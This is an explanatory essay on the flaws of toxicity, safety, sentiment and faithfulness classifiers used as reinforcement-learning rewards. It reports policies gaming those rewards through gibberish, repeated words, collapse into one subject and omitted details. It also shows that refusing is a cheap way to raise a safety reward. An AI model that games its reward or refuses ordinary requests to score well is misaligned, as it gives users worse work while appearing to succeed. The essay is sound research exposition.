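| Dataset | Kind of text | Perspective's AUC | Best AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
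| Civil Comments | Explicit, long | 97.2% | 97.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, machine-written | 82.9% | 87.2% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| SBIC | Implicit, human-written | 73.9% | 81.1% | 21.8% | 55% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short | 70.2% | 87.3% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Perspective does best on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw's own researchers published. The 2026 review points out that high agreement with labels from Jigsaw's scheme shows only that the classifier learned the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity.

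Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ToxiGen texts, the most striking failure in the table. These texts express hate implicitly, demeaning a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language without slurs. One sentence ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming any group. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the dataset is partly synthetic, but Perspective also missed 55% of the human-written implicit hate in SBIC.

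However, the miss rate overstates the problem for training on a continuous score. The miss rate depends on the threshold for calling a text toxic, while a continuous reward depends on how texts score relative to one another. Perspective still gives the hateful text the higher score in 82.9% of ToxiGen pairs. A developer who rewards only the label loses this information, because three quarters of the hateful texts would earn the full reward.

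Scores are even less dependable when researchers use them to measure a related but different property. The 2026 review reports a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, which people had labelled for political incivility. Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found that people saw clear differences in civility between three American news programmes, but Perspective's scores didn't reliably distinguish them. The scores were especially noisy for speech that people rated between civil and borderline, and a policy's alternative continuations of an ordinary prompt often fall within that range.

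Some tasks are hard even for classifiers trained on them. On a set of tweets labelled for hatred of women or immigrants, Lees and colleagues measured an F1 of 52% for Perspective, averaged over the two classes. Models trained on tweets from the same task averaged about the same, and the best runs reached 56%. On "covert" toxicity such as microaggressions, Jigsaw's newer model had an AUC of only 60.7%, even after extra training on examples.

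### Words that raise the score

Many of Perspective's errors come from its reliance on particular words. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective had rated far more toxic than their participants did. In 82% of them, the cause was profanity that the participants didn't mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though no participant found it at all toxic. Adding spaces between the words in "nofuckingbody" raised the score of a comment containing it from 0.21 to 0.93. Among comments that Perspective had rated too low, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

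Names of groups can also raise the score. In Jigsaw's early tests, the classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, probably because comments mentioning gay people were toxic more often than comments in general in the training data, so it learned to associate the word with toxicity. As Rieder and Skop describe, Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as non-toxic examples. This works only for terms that someone thought to include.

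*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh et al., 2021) looked for terms that a list like this would miss. The researchers searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective had scored as toxic, then put each word into 33 template sentences to see how it changed the score. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. The method also found insults that Perspective scored too low. A common Hindi obscenity followed by "let it go!" scored 0.10, while the English equivalent in the same sentence scored 0.97. People from the countries concerned largely agreed with the researchers about which words were offensive.

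These scores predate the multilingual model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021, so they may not describe the latest version. But the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues still found that all five moderation services relied on identity terms. Google's commercial service did worst, flagging 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

Dialect has a similar effect. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a 2019 University of Washington study in which Perspective was more likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English than if they were in white-aligned English. Researchers have found the same pattern in academic classifiers. Such a classifier rewards a model for avoiding the dialect as well as abuse, and detoxified models can lose the dialect as a result.

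Whether these errors matter depends on whether training targets low or high scores. Kumar and colleagues deliberately filled their sample with disputed comments, then compared Perspective's classifications with the majority view of their raters in each band of scores. The two agreed on 98% of comments scoring below 0.1, but on only 51% of those scoring above 0.9. Detoxification trains the policy towards low scores, where agreement was highest. But the low-scoring comments in the sample were ordinary posts by people who weren't trying to get a low score, so they differ from text that training has selected for low scores.

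The published record may also make Perspective look worse than its competitors. According to the 2026 review, Jigsaw documented its models and published its own bias tests, so outsiders had far more to criticize. The review also reports that Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech classifiers in realistic tests, though it still performed poorly.

### Retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users, and offered no way to keep using an old version. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it meant that the same text could get different scores in different years.

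*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, the standard collection of sentence openings for toxicity tests. The dataset's creators had scored it by September 2020, and Pozzobon's team rescored it in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000.

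Language models therefore seemed to improve without changing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the average toxicity of GPT-3's worst continuations of toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the same texts were scored again. Scores did not all fall in proportion, so the ranking of models changed too. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The ranking of detoxification methods also changed. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* collects GPT-2 results for DExperts, PPO and Quark from papers of different years, so those results may have the same problem.

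Perspective is due to close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that there is now less demand for a standalone tool and that the company won't help users migrate. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat Quark's detoxification experiment as published, because it used Perspective's score as its reward. Researchers also won't be able to score a new method's output with Perspective, but they can still compare it with an older method's output by scoring both with another classifier, if the older method's texts survive.

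The 2026 review released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve part of the record. Researchers can use the archive to compare another classifier's scores with Perspective's on the same texts. It can't supply rewards for fine-tuning, because the policy being trained keeps generating new texts that the archive has no scores for.

Downloadable classifiers avoid the problem of unannounced changes, because anyone can keep a copy of a particular version, but they don't necessarily measure anything different. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

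### Guard models draw the line in different places

Unlike Perspective, guard models can take context into account. Some also read a written safety policy along with the text, so developers can change the definition without retraining the model. But developers still have to choose a definition, and available guard models and test sets use different ones.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much this matters. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version on three sets of prompts.

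| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

Both columns use the same model and prompts, but switching from strict to loose raises the score on ToxicChat by 13.9 points and lowers it on Aegis by 15.4. This is because the people who labelled Aegis counted many borderline prompts as unsafe and those who labelled ToxicChat didn't. A guard model with only two labels can't match both standards. WildGuard, for example, gets 89.4 on Aegis but 72.1 on the OpenAI set, where it flags too many prompts.

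For a reward, the labels on responses matter more than those on prompts, and the two modes are closer on responses. Qwen3Guard's F1 on the responses in Aegis 2.0 is 86.1 in strict mode and 86.4 in loose mode. Scores still vary widely between guard models. On the responses in SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 45.2, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode has 70.5.

Guard models also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the other pairs of automated judges had 0.47 and 0.48. The judges' scores still showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many responses. This is more reassuring for comparing the safety of two models than for training on the scores, because the policy learns from the score of each response.

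*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the safety rules of real platforms and found that performance varied widely between categories of harm. The models were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed a good deal of unsafe content. A policy trained with such a guard model as its reward signal would receive a full reward for many of the harmful responses the guard model misses.

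### What a sentiment score leaves out

Sentiment seems simpler, since most people can tell a favourable review from a hostile one. The labels are also easy to collect, because reviewers supply them as star ratings. The IMDb dataset used in the film-review recipe labels a review positive if its author gave the film at least 7 stars out of 10 and negative if the author gave it 4 or fewer. It leaves out reviews with 5 or 6 stars.

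The training data limits what the sentiment score means. Each label records the reviewer's opinion of the film, not the mood of the text, so an admiring review of a war film can be labeled positive even if it is full of death and cruelty. The data also contained no lukewarm reviews, so the classifier had no examples from which to learn how to score neutral text. It still gives such text a score, and a policy that starts from a neutral opening is rewarded for raising that score.

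The less a text resembles a review, the less clear it is what a high score from a review-trained sentiment classifier means. The Amazon-review classifier that Ziegler and colleagues used on book excerpts worked well as a known reward, but the words satisfied customers use are a poor guide to whether a scene in a novel is happy. In a chat, the best answer to someone whose father has just died may contain little that a review classifier would score as positive.

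SiEBERT, the sentiment classifier that *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* uses, was trained on 15 datasets of reviews, tweets and other texts. According to its documentation, it averages 93.2% accuracy on held-out texts from those datasets, compared with 78.1% for a smaller model trained only on sentences from film reviews. When its developers left one dataset out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that SiEBERT works on many kinds of human writing, but its only classes are positive and negative, so it can't label a text neutral.

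Sentiment classifiers are known to handle negation poorly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language software on many simple sentences that each require one particular skill. One test used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which a classifier should label positive or neutral. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon mislabeled at least 90% of them. A version of BERT trained on film-review sentences mislabeled 85%, and a version of RoBERTa, a related model, mislabeled 7%. But RoBERTa mislabeled 30% of sentences in which a long aside separated "I wouldn't say" from the praise it negated. All these systems do well on ordinary test sets, where the correct label rarely depends on such constructions.

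The dictionary reward that Marks and colleagues used ignores negation by design, so "good" adds the same amount to the reward in "not good" as it does on its own.

Sentiment classifiers can also score a sentence differently depending on the gender or race of the person it mentions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems on 8,640 short sentences. Pairs of sentences differed only in a name or a word for a person, as in "Alonzo feels angry" and "Adam feels angry". More than three quarters of the systems tended to give higher scores to one gender or race. For anger, fear and sadness, most gave higher scores to sentences with African American names, and for joy most gave higher scores to sentences with European American names. The differences were usually below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

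A difference of 0.03 in sentiment score would hardly matter when counting favourable reviews, but it can matter in training, especially with GRPO, which magnifies small differences. If two equally cheerful continuations differ only in a character's name, training favours the one whose name gets the higher score.

### Why test accuracy says little about a reward

A classifier's test accuracy measures how often it is right about texts that people wrote or collected before fine-tuning began. When the classifier is used as a reward, it has to be right about texts that the policy writes during fine-tuning. The policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including texts that the classifier scores highly by mistake.

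In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(r/β) applies to both the classifier's errors and its correct judgements. Underrating a good text makes it rarer, which does limited damage, but greatly overrating a bad text makes it much more common. Test accuracy treats these errors as equally serious and reflects only how often they occur in the test set.

The two measures can be far apart. Suppose half of the reference model's texts are good and half are bad, and the classifier gives p = 0.95 to the good ones and 0.05 to nearly all the bad ones. The remaining bad texts, which are one in a thousand of all the model's texts, get 0.999. On a test set drawn from the reference model, this classifier is 99.9% accurate. If the reward is the log-odds and β is 1, the misclassified texts make up 9.5% of the optimal policy's output. If β is 0.5, they make up 85%, and the policy is 5.5 nats from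 the reference model, within the film-review recipe's target of 6.

Suppose another classifier misclassifies one bad text in ten as good, but never scores any text above 0.95. Its accuracy is 95%, yet about 9% of the optimal policy's output is bad whether β is 1 or 0.5, because no bad text scores higher than the good ones. At β = 0.5, this less accurate classifier is the better reward, which a developer could not tell from the two accuracy figures.

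The result also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward were log p instead of the log-odds, the texts that fool the first classifier would make up only 0.2% of the output at β = 0.5. So there is no general rule for predicting a policy's quality from the accuracy of the classifier it was trained on.

Real toxicity classifiers give very low scores to some harmful texts, such as implicit hate, insults the classifier never learned, and profanity with the spaces removed. These errors are damaging when the score is used as a reward, but they may be rare in a test set of ordinary comments. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in Civil Comments with look-alike characters, as people do to evade moderation, and every classifier they tested got worse as the share of replaced letters rose. Extra training on altered text restored their own model's performance on that kind of alteration, but a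 policy under training can produce other kinds that developers haven't anticipated.

Test sets also tend to contain easier comparisons than training does. An AUC of 97% means that the classifier scores the toxic text higher in 97% of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text, drawn from all kinds of conversations. Fine-tuning compares continuations of a single prompt, which may all be harmless or all be mildly rude. Perspective's noisy scores for borderline speech therefore indicate its value as a reward signal better than its performance on the full range of comments does.

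Test accuracy is more informative when the policy stays close to the reference model. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, texts that fool the 99.9% accurate classifier in the example above would make up 1.6% of the output at n = 16 and 12% at n = 128.

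## Exploits that add what the classifier rewards

A policy can raise its sentiment score by writing happier text, or by adding words that the classifier merely associates with happy text. Training reinforces both, because the reward is a single number that doesn't distinguish between them. It shifts the policy toward whatever raises the score most for the smallest departure from the reference model. The resulting exploits range from nonsense strings to habits that no reader would notice in a single text.

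### What a feature costs

The formula for the optimal policy shows how large an advantage a feature needs before it takes over. Suppose a feature, such as a particular word, appears in a share f of the reference model's continuations. Suppose also that it adds g to the reward of any text that contains it, and that the rest of the reward doesn't depend on it. Under the optimal policy, the odds that a text has the feature are

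f/(1−f) × exp(g/β)

With β at 0.2, a word that appears in one text in a thousand before fine-tuning will appear in 13% of the optimal policy's texts if it adds 1 to the reward, and in 96% if it adds 2. The share passes one half when the added reward g exceeds about β log(1/f), where f is the word's original frequency. This threshold is 1.4 for the word above and only 2.8 for a word that appears in one text in a million. Since 2.8 is about half the gap in reward between the "good" and "bad" sentences in the film-review recipe, rarity offers little protection.

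A policy can learn only from texts that it writes. A word that appears in one sample in a million will probably never turn up among the recipe's 20,000 or so samples, while a word that appears in one in a thousand will turn up in about 20. Each time the word earns a high reward, the policy becomes more likely to write it again, which gives training more examples to reinforce. A word that fits after any prompt is also easier to learn, because every prompt in the batch pushes the policy toward it, whereas the changes that would make a story happier differ from story to story.

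### Text that stops being language

Without a KL penalty, a policy can add any feature the classifier rewards without being penalized for unnatural text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy this way against their Amazon-review classifier. Given an excerpt about a woman's love for a man, the policy continued with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It produced the same words after an argument about someone's clothes and after a conversation about a man who might have been on an aircraft that exploded. The mean score was about 8 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

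A second version of the experiment added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable. The target was 30 nats over 24 tokens, roughly equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. The output became more varied. It included the names Liam and Chloe, the phrase "Love this ride", and many copies of "prisingly", the tail end of "surprisingly". But it was still gibberish, since the bonus doesn't reward resemblance to English, and it scored as high as before.

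The classifier had learned from product reviews, presumably almost all in intelligible English, so nothing in its training data would teach it to give nonsense a low score. It could learn that "easily" and "instantly" are common in positive reviews, and "love this ride" would fit a bicycle review.

With the KL penalty, training with the same classifier produced fluent text that still read somewhat like a product review. In one excerpt, a character called Ailia stands up as calmly as she can in a tense scene. The original model continued with "I will not fight." The policy trained on the classifier wrote "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." Human labellers compared this policy with one trained on 5,000 human judgements of which continuation was the most positive and happy. They preferred the second policy's continuations in 77% of contexts. The comparison somewhat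 favours the second policy, since its training judgements came from the same pool of labellers. Still, it suggests that a policy can write readable text that scores well on a review classifier but that people don't regard as a happy story.

A programming error in the same project produced the opposite combination, fluent text with a reversed reward. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the policy close to natural language while training pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text.

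The reward in this case came from human labels, not from the review classifier. The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, even if its sentiment was positive. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

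The reward model had correctly learned what the labellers disliked, and the policy learned to produce it, so this was not strictly an exploit. Comparing this run with the one that had no penalty shows the separate effects of the two terms in the objective. The KL penalty kept the output readable but did not influence whether anybody wanted it.

### A policy that wrote about weddings

A policy can also stay fluent while losing almost all variety in its subjects. The best-known example is an anecdote in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture about language models that repeatedly give nearly the same output. The post's author heard the story from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, and retells it as "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive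 sentiment, and the model's stories ended up describing a wedding party whatever opening it received.

The transition was usually smooth and made sense in the story. At least once, though, the model broke off, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. The prompts all came from a collection of fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't look into the behaviour further. The account is second-hand and doesn't include figures, the strength of the KL penalty, or whether the reward model was trained on reviews or on human comparisons.

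A commenter on the post suggested that the sentiment model was weak and was probably much more confident that weddings were positive than that other happy events were. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring continuation wherever the story began. The commenter contrasted this with a reward for doing what the user has asked, under which different requests have different best answers. Because a sentiment reward doesn't depend on the request, one subject can score highest for every prompt.

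The KL penalty can rule out gibberish, but it does little to prevent this kind of collapse, because changing the subject adds little KL divergence. Under the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment, a policy could write only the reference model's stories on a single subject, such as weddings, even if that subject comes up only once in 22,000 stories. Gibberish adds far more. A text of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model, contributes about 221 nats.

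The post describes the section break as a possible instance of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position from which more outcomes are reachable, because the text after a break doesn't have to follow directly from the story so far. It predicts that the model would use breaks more often when no short, plausible route led from the opening to a wedding. Section breaks are also common in fiction, so inserting one is an easy way to reach a subject that the opening makes unlikely. This explanation gives the same prediction without any appeal to power.

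Common measures of variety, such as the entropy of the next token, can miss a collapse of this sort. A comment on the 2023 blog post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* explains this using Christiano's example. A policy may have as many plausible next tokens as an ordinary model, yet every sequence of choices may lead to a wedding. The commenter compares this to a grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent, where many different moves are equally good and all end in the same result.

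### How a classifier comes to reward the wrong feature

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied why classifiers overrate some texts, which is rarely clear from anecdotes and odd samples. They trained classifiers on data with known flaws, then trained small text generators with those classifiers as the reward. They distinguish three causes: wrong labels, accidental correlations in correctly labelled data, and kinds of text missing from the data.

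Pang and colleagues used Sudoku for their controlled experiments because a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. A valid Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid in which no digit repeats within a row, a column or any of nine 3-by-3 boxes. They wrote each grid as a string of 81 digits, gave the generator the first 36 to 80 and had it write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. In each experiment, they introduced a different flaw into the classifier's training data.

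| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's data | Test accuracy | Mean reward in training | Grids actually valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, labelled valid | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Accidental correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a digit in the last row | 99.9% | About 0.96 | About 7% |
| Missing kinds of text | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

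In the first experiment, the 500 wrong labels made up 0.1% of the positive examples and 0.05% of all examples. The mislabeled grids were the only ones in the data that ended in 7. The classifier learned this connection and accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. The problem did not show up in its test accuracy, partly because the test set came from the same data, in which accepting such a grid counted as correct.

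Soon after reinforcement learning began, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct solutions. The generator could get the classifier's approval with that one digit instead of satisfying all 27 constraints of a valid grid. A generator trained only to imitate the positive examples, including the 500 mislabeled ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The same errors therefore did limited harm as examples to imitate but ruined the generator when they shaped a reward.

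In the second experiment, all the labels were correct. The researchers drew valid and invalid grids at random, and nearly every invalid one happened to repeat a digit in the last row. A classifier could therefore do almost perfectly by checking that row and ignoring the other 26 constraints. During the first 1,500 steps of training, the generator wrote about 133,000 grids without a repeat in the last row, of which 92.8% were invalid. The classifier gave the valid ones an average score of 0.999 and the invalid ones 0.983, so once the last row had no repeats, solving the whole puzzle added only 0.016 to the average reward.

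Such a correlation is spurious, meaning it holds in the data but is not part of the target property. Pang and colleagues also found spurious correlations in real data when they trained a system to translate Chinese into English. Experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation in a large set. A classifier trained on these marks predicted whether each token was free of error, and its predictions served as the reward.

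The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked, so the classifier gave the token "..." a score close to 1. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The system trained only by imitation scored 23.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0 in any of the reinforcement learning runs, all of which had a KL penalty.

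In other runs, the systems overused different words. The word "conduct" makes up only 0.01% of the tokens in the experts' data, but about 95% of its occurrences had no marked errors. One trained system used it in sentence after sentence, writing that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" where the human translation said they reported evidence of the Zika virus. In another run, the system overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if developers banned particular words, the system would exploit others, or features too obscure for a person to recognize.

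Unlike the gibberish that Ziegler's policy wrote, these exploits use ordinary English that is often correct, such as an ellipsis or a formal verb. The classifier scored "conduct" accurately in the translations it was trained on, where systems and people used the word mainly when it fitted. Its scores for the word became inaccurate once the policy used "conduct" because it scored well.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

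The third cause, covariate shift, involves no misleading pattern in the data. In the corresponding Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1, so the data didn't show how to score grids with other endings. The classifier accepted 0.1% of invalid grids that ended in 1 and 65.9% of those that ended in another digit. The generator's reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

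A summarizing system showed the same effect with real text. It was trained to write summaries that were faithful to every article in a group, using a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy as the reward. After training, more than 90% of its summaries had at most two tokens, while the shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven. A summary that short can hardly contradict an article, so the classifier's label was arguably correct, but the summary was useless. This exploit resembles those in which a policy avoids a penalty by leaving things out, such as by refusing to answer or dropping a topic.

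In another translation experiment, from German to English, Pang and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward, a model trained on experts' ratings to score a whole translation. The average score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but as it rose, the translations of long passages became more and more repetitive. One ended with variations on "and then, you know".

The researchers measured repetition as the share of three-token sequences that had already occurred in the same translation. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data had a share above 40%, so the data contained almost no examples of heavy repetition. On long passages, BLEURT gave translations above that level an average score of 42.7, and translations with less than 20% repetition an average of 42.3. Because these scores were so close, the reward did not discourage the system from repeating itself.

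Stronger KL penalties didn't remove the repetition. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages only text that the reference model rarely writes. Pang and colleagues point out that models trained by imitation often assign high probability to repetitive texts and to unreasonably short ones. In the formula above, f is already large for such texts, so a tiny advantage in reward is enough to make them more common.

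The experiments show that each cause can ruin a generator, but not how often this happens in practice. The generators were small, specialized models, and in the Sudoku experiments the researchers usually chose the β that gave the highest reward from the flawed classifier, a choice that favours exploitation. They don't expect the same outcome under every setting. Larger models are not necessarily safer, though. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose monitoring and a video game, in which more capable agents exploited a faulty reward more effectively and did worse at the real task.

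### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT developed a similar habit, which OpenAI traced to a single reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%, as the model put these creatures into its metaphors. The increase didn't alarm staff at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4, and they looked for the cause.

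The creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the difference came from the personality's written instructions, which asked for "playful use of language", but the instructions alone don't explain why the creatures became more common from one model to the next.

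OpenAI then examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because the compared outputs answered the same problem. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but a small difference could have been enough, since training strengthens any advantage that recurs across many prompts.

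OpenAI does not state what kind of model gave this reward. It may have been a narrow classifier for style, a preference-trained reward model or a general language model acting as a grader. The case is therefore evidence about learned rewards in general, and only possibly about classifiers. Still, it closely resembles the "conduct" runs, because a word that often accompanied the desired style became an easy way to score well on it.

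A goblin in a metaphor is not a mistake, unlike "conduct the evidence". OpenAI says that a single one could be harmless or even charming, and a careful reader who judged answers individually might well have agreed with the reward. The problem was how often goblins appeared, which a reward that scores one text at a time can't measure. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this problem. As Pang and colleagues note, training with such a penalty can't enforce conditions on a model's outputs as a whole, such as a limit on how many may contain a given word.

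Training applied the Nerdy reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to samples without those instructions, where mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. In a real model, the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so a change that raises the reward on some prompts can also change the answers to others.

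OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own writing then reinforced the habit. Developers often use outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for later rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, and many of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins. The model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If a model that already has the habit becomes the reference model for the next round of reinforcement learning, the KL penalty no longer discourages the habit, because the reference model shares it.

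OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI gave the version in Codex a written instruction not to mention the creatures.

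## Exploits that avoid what the classifier penalises

A toxicity or safety reward works mainly as a penalty. Most ordinary texts already score close to the maximum, and the reward drops only when a text contains something that the classifier associates with abuse or danger. Being informative, relevant or complete does not raise the score. A policy can increase its reward by removing only the objectionable part of an answer, but writing less, changing the subject or refusing to answer also works and is usually easier to learn.

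### Why avoidance is cheap

A policy can pass the classifier more often by writing shorter texts, because each additional sentence might be flagged. If the classifier flags any given sentence with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, a text of twenty sentences passes 67% of the time, one of five sentences 90%, and a single sentence 98%. To shorten its texts, the policy only has to make the end-of-text token more probable, whereas making long texts pass as often as short ones requires learning what the classifier flags.

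The KL penalty does little to discourage refusals. If the reference model refuses a prompt one time in ten, a policy that always refuses it, in the same words the reference model uses, has a KL divergence of only log 10, or 2.3 nats, well within the film-review recipe's target of 6. Refusing is also quick to learn, because the same few sentences suit almost any dangerous prompt.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The reference model gives a careful warning 80% of the time, a reckless recipe 10% and a refusal 10%. The classifier assigns a probability p that each answer is safe, which is 0.999 for the refusal, 0.05 for the recipe and 0.9 for the warning, which names the same chemicals as the recipe. If the reward is log p, refusals make up 12% of the optimal policy's answers when β is 1 and 26% when β is 0.1. If the reward is the log-odds and β is 1, they make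 up 93%. Recipes make up less than 1% in all three cases, so a developer who measured only safety would see almost no difference between the three policies.

### Summaries that leave things out

A classifier for factual consistency penalizes unsupported statements, and a summary that states less has fewer chances to include one. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, measured how far a policy exploits this. They trained Google's language model T5 to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the summary follows from the article, and the reward was the log of that probability.

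They multiplied this reward by 1 − α and the KL term by α, which is equivalent to a log p reward with β = α/(1 − α). The table compares the original model with two policies trained with β = 0.25 and β = 0.11. The two runs also used different sampling temperatures.

| | Original model | β = 0.25 | β = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
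| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers what matters, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

With the weaker penalty, summaries became 18% shorter, and people liked them better. Much of this is due to the dataset, whose reference summaries are the articles' own opening sentences. Raters found only 23.6% of these sentences fully supported by the rest of the article. A model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details, and leaving those out improves the summary.

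A policy could also avoid the penalty by copying the article word for word, since a copied sentence can hardly contradict its source. The policy trained by Roit and colleagues used more of the article's vocabulary, but a measure close to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens. They conclude that it didn't resort to copying.

They also examined 60 summaries on which the classifier's verdict had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. One summary originally said that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and the later version left out the offence. In another 13, the policy had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two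 astronauts.

These changes remove details that lower the reward and leave the main point of a summary intact, but they don't correct errors that the classifier misses. Most raters found 39 of 100 summaries from the β = 0.11 policy unsupported. In 28 of the 39, the error was a small detail that wasn't in the article, such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier had accepted most of these.

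The summarizers in the table have 11 billion parameters. With the same settings as the β = 0.25 run, a version with 220 million parameters raised its reward more crudely, by writing summaries half as long as the originals. Pang and colleagues' summarizer failed in the same way. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger policy can more easily satisfy both the reward and the KL penalty, and that a larger reference model may assign lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty more effective.

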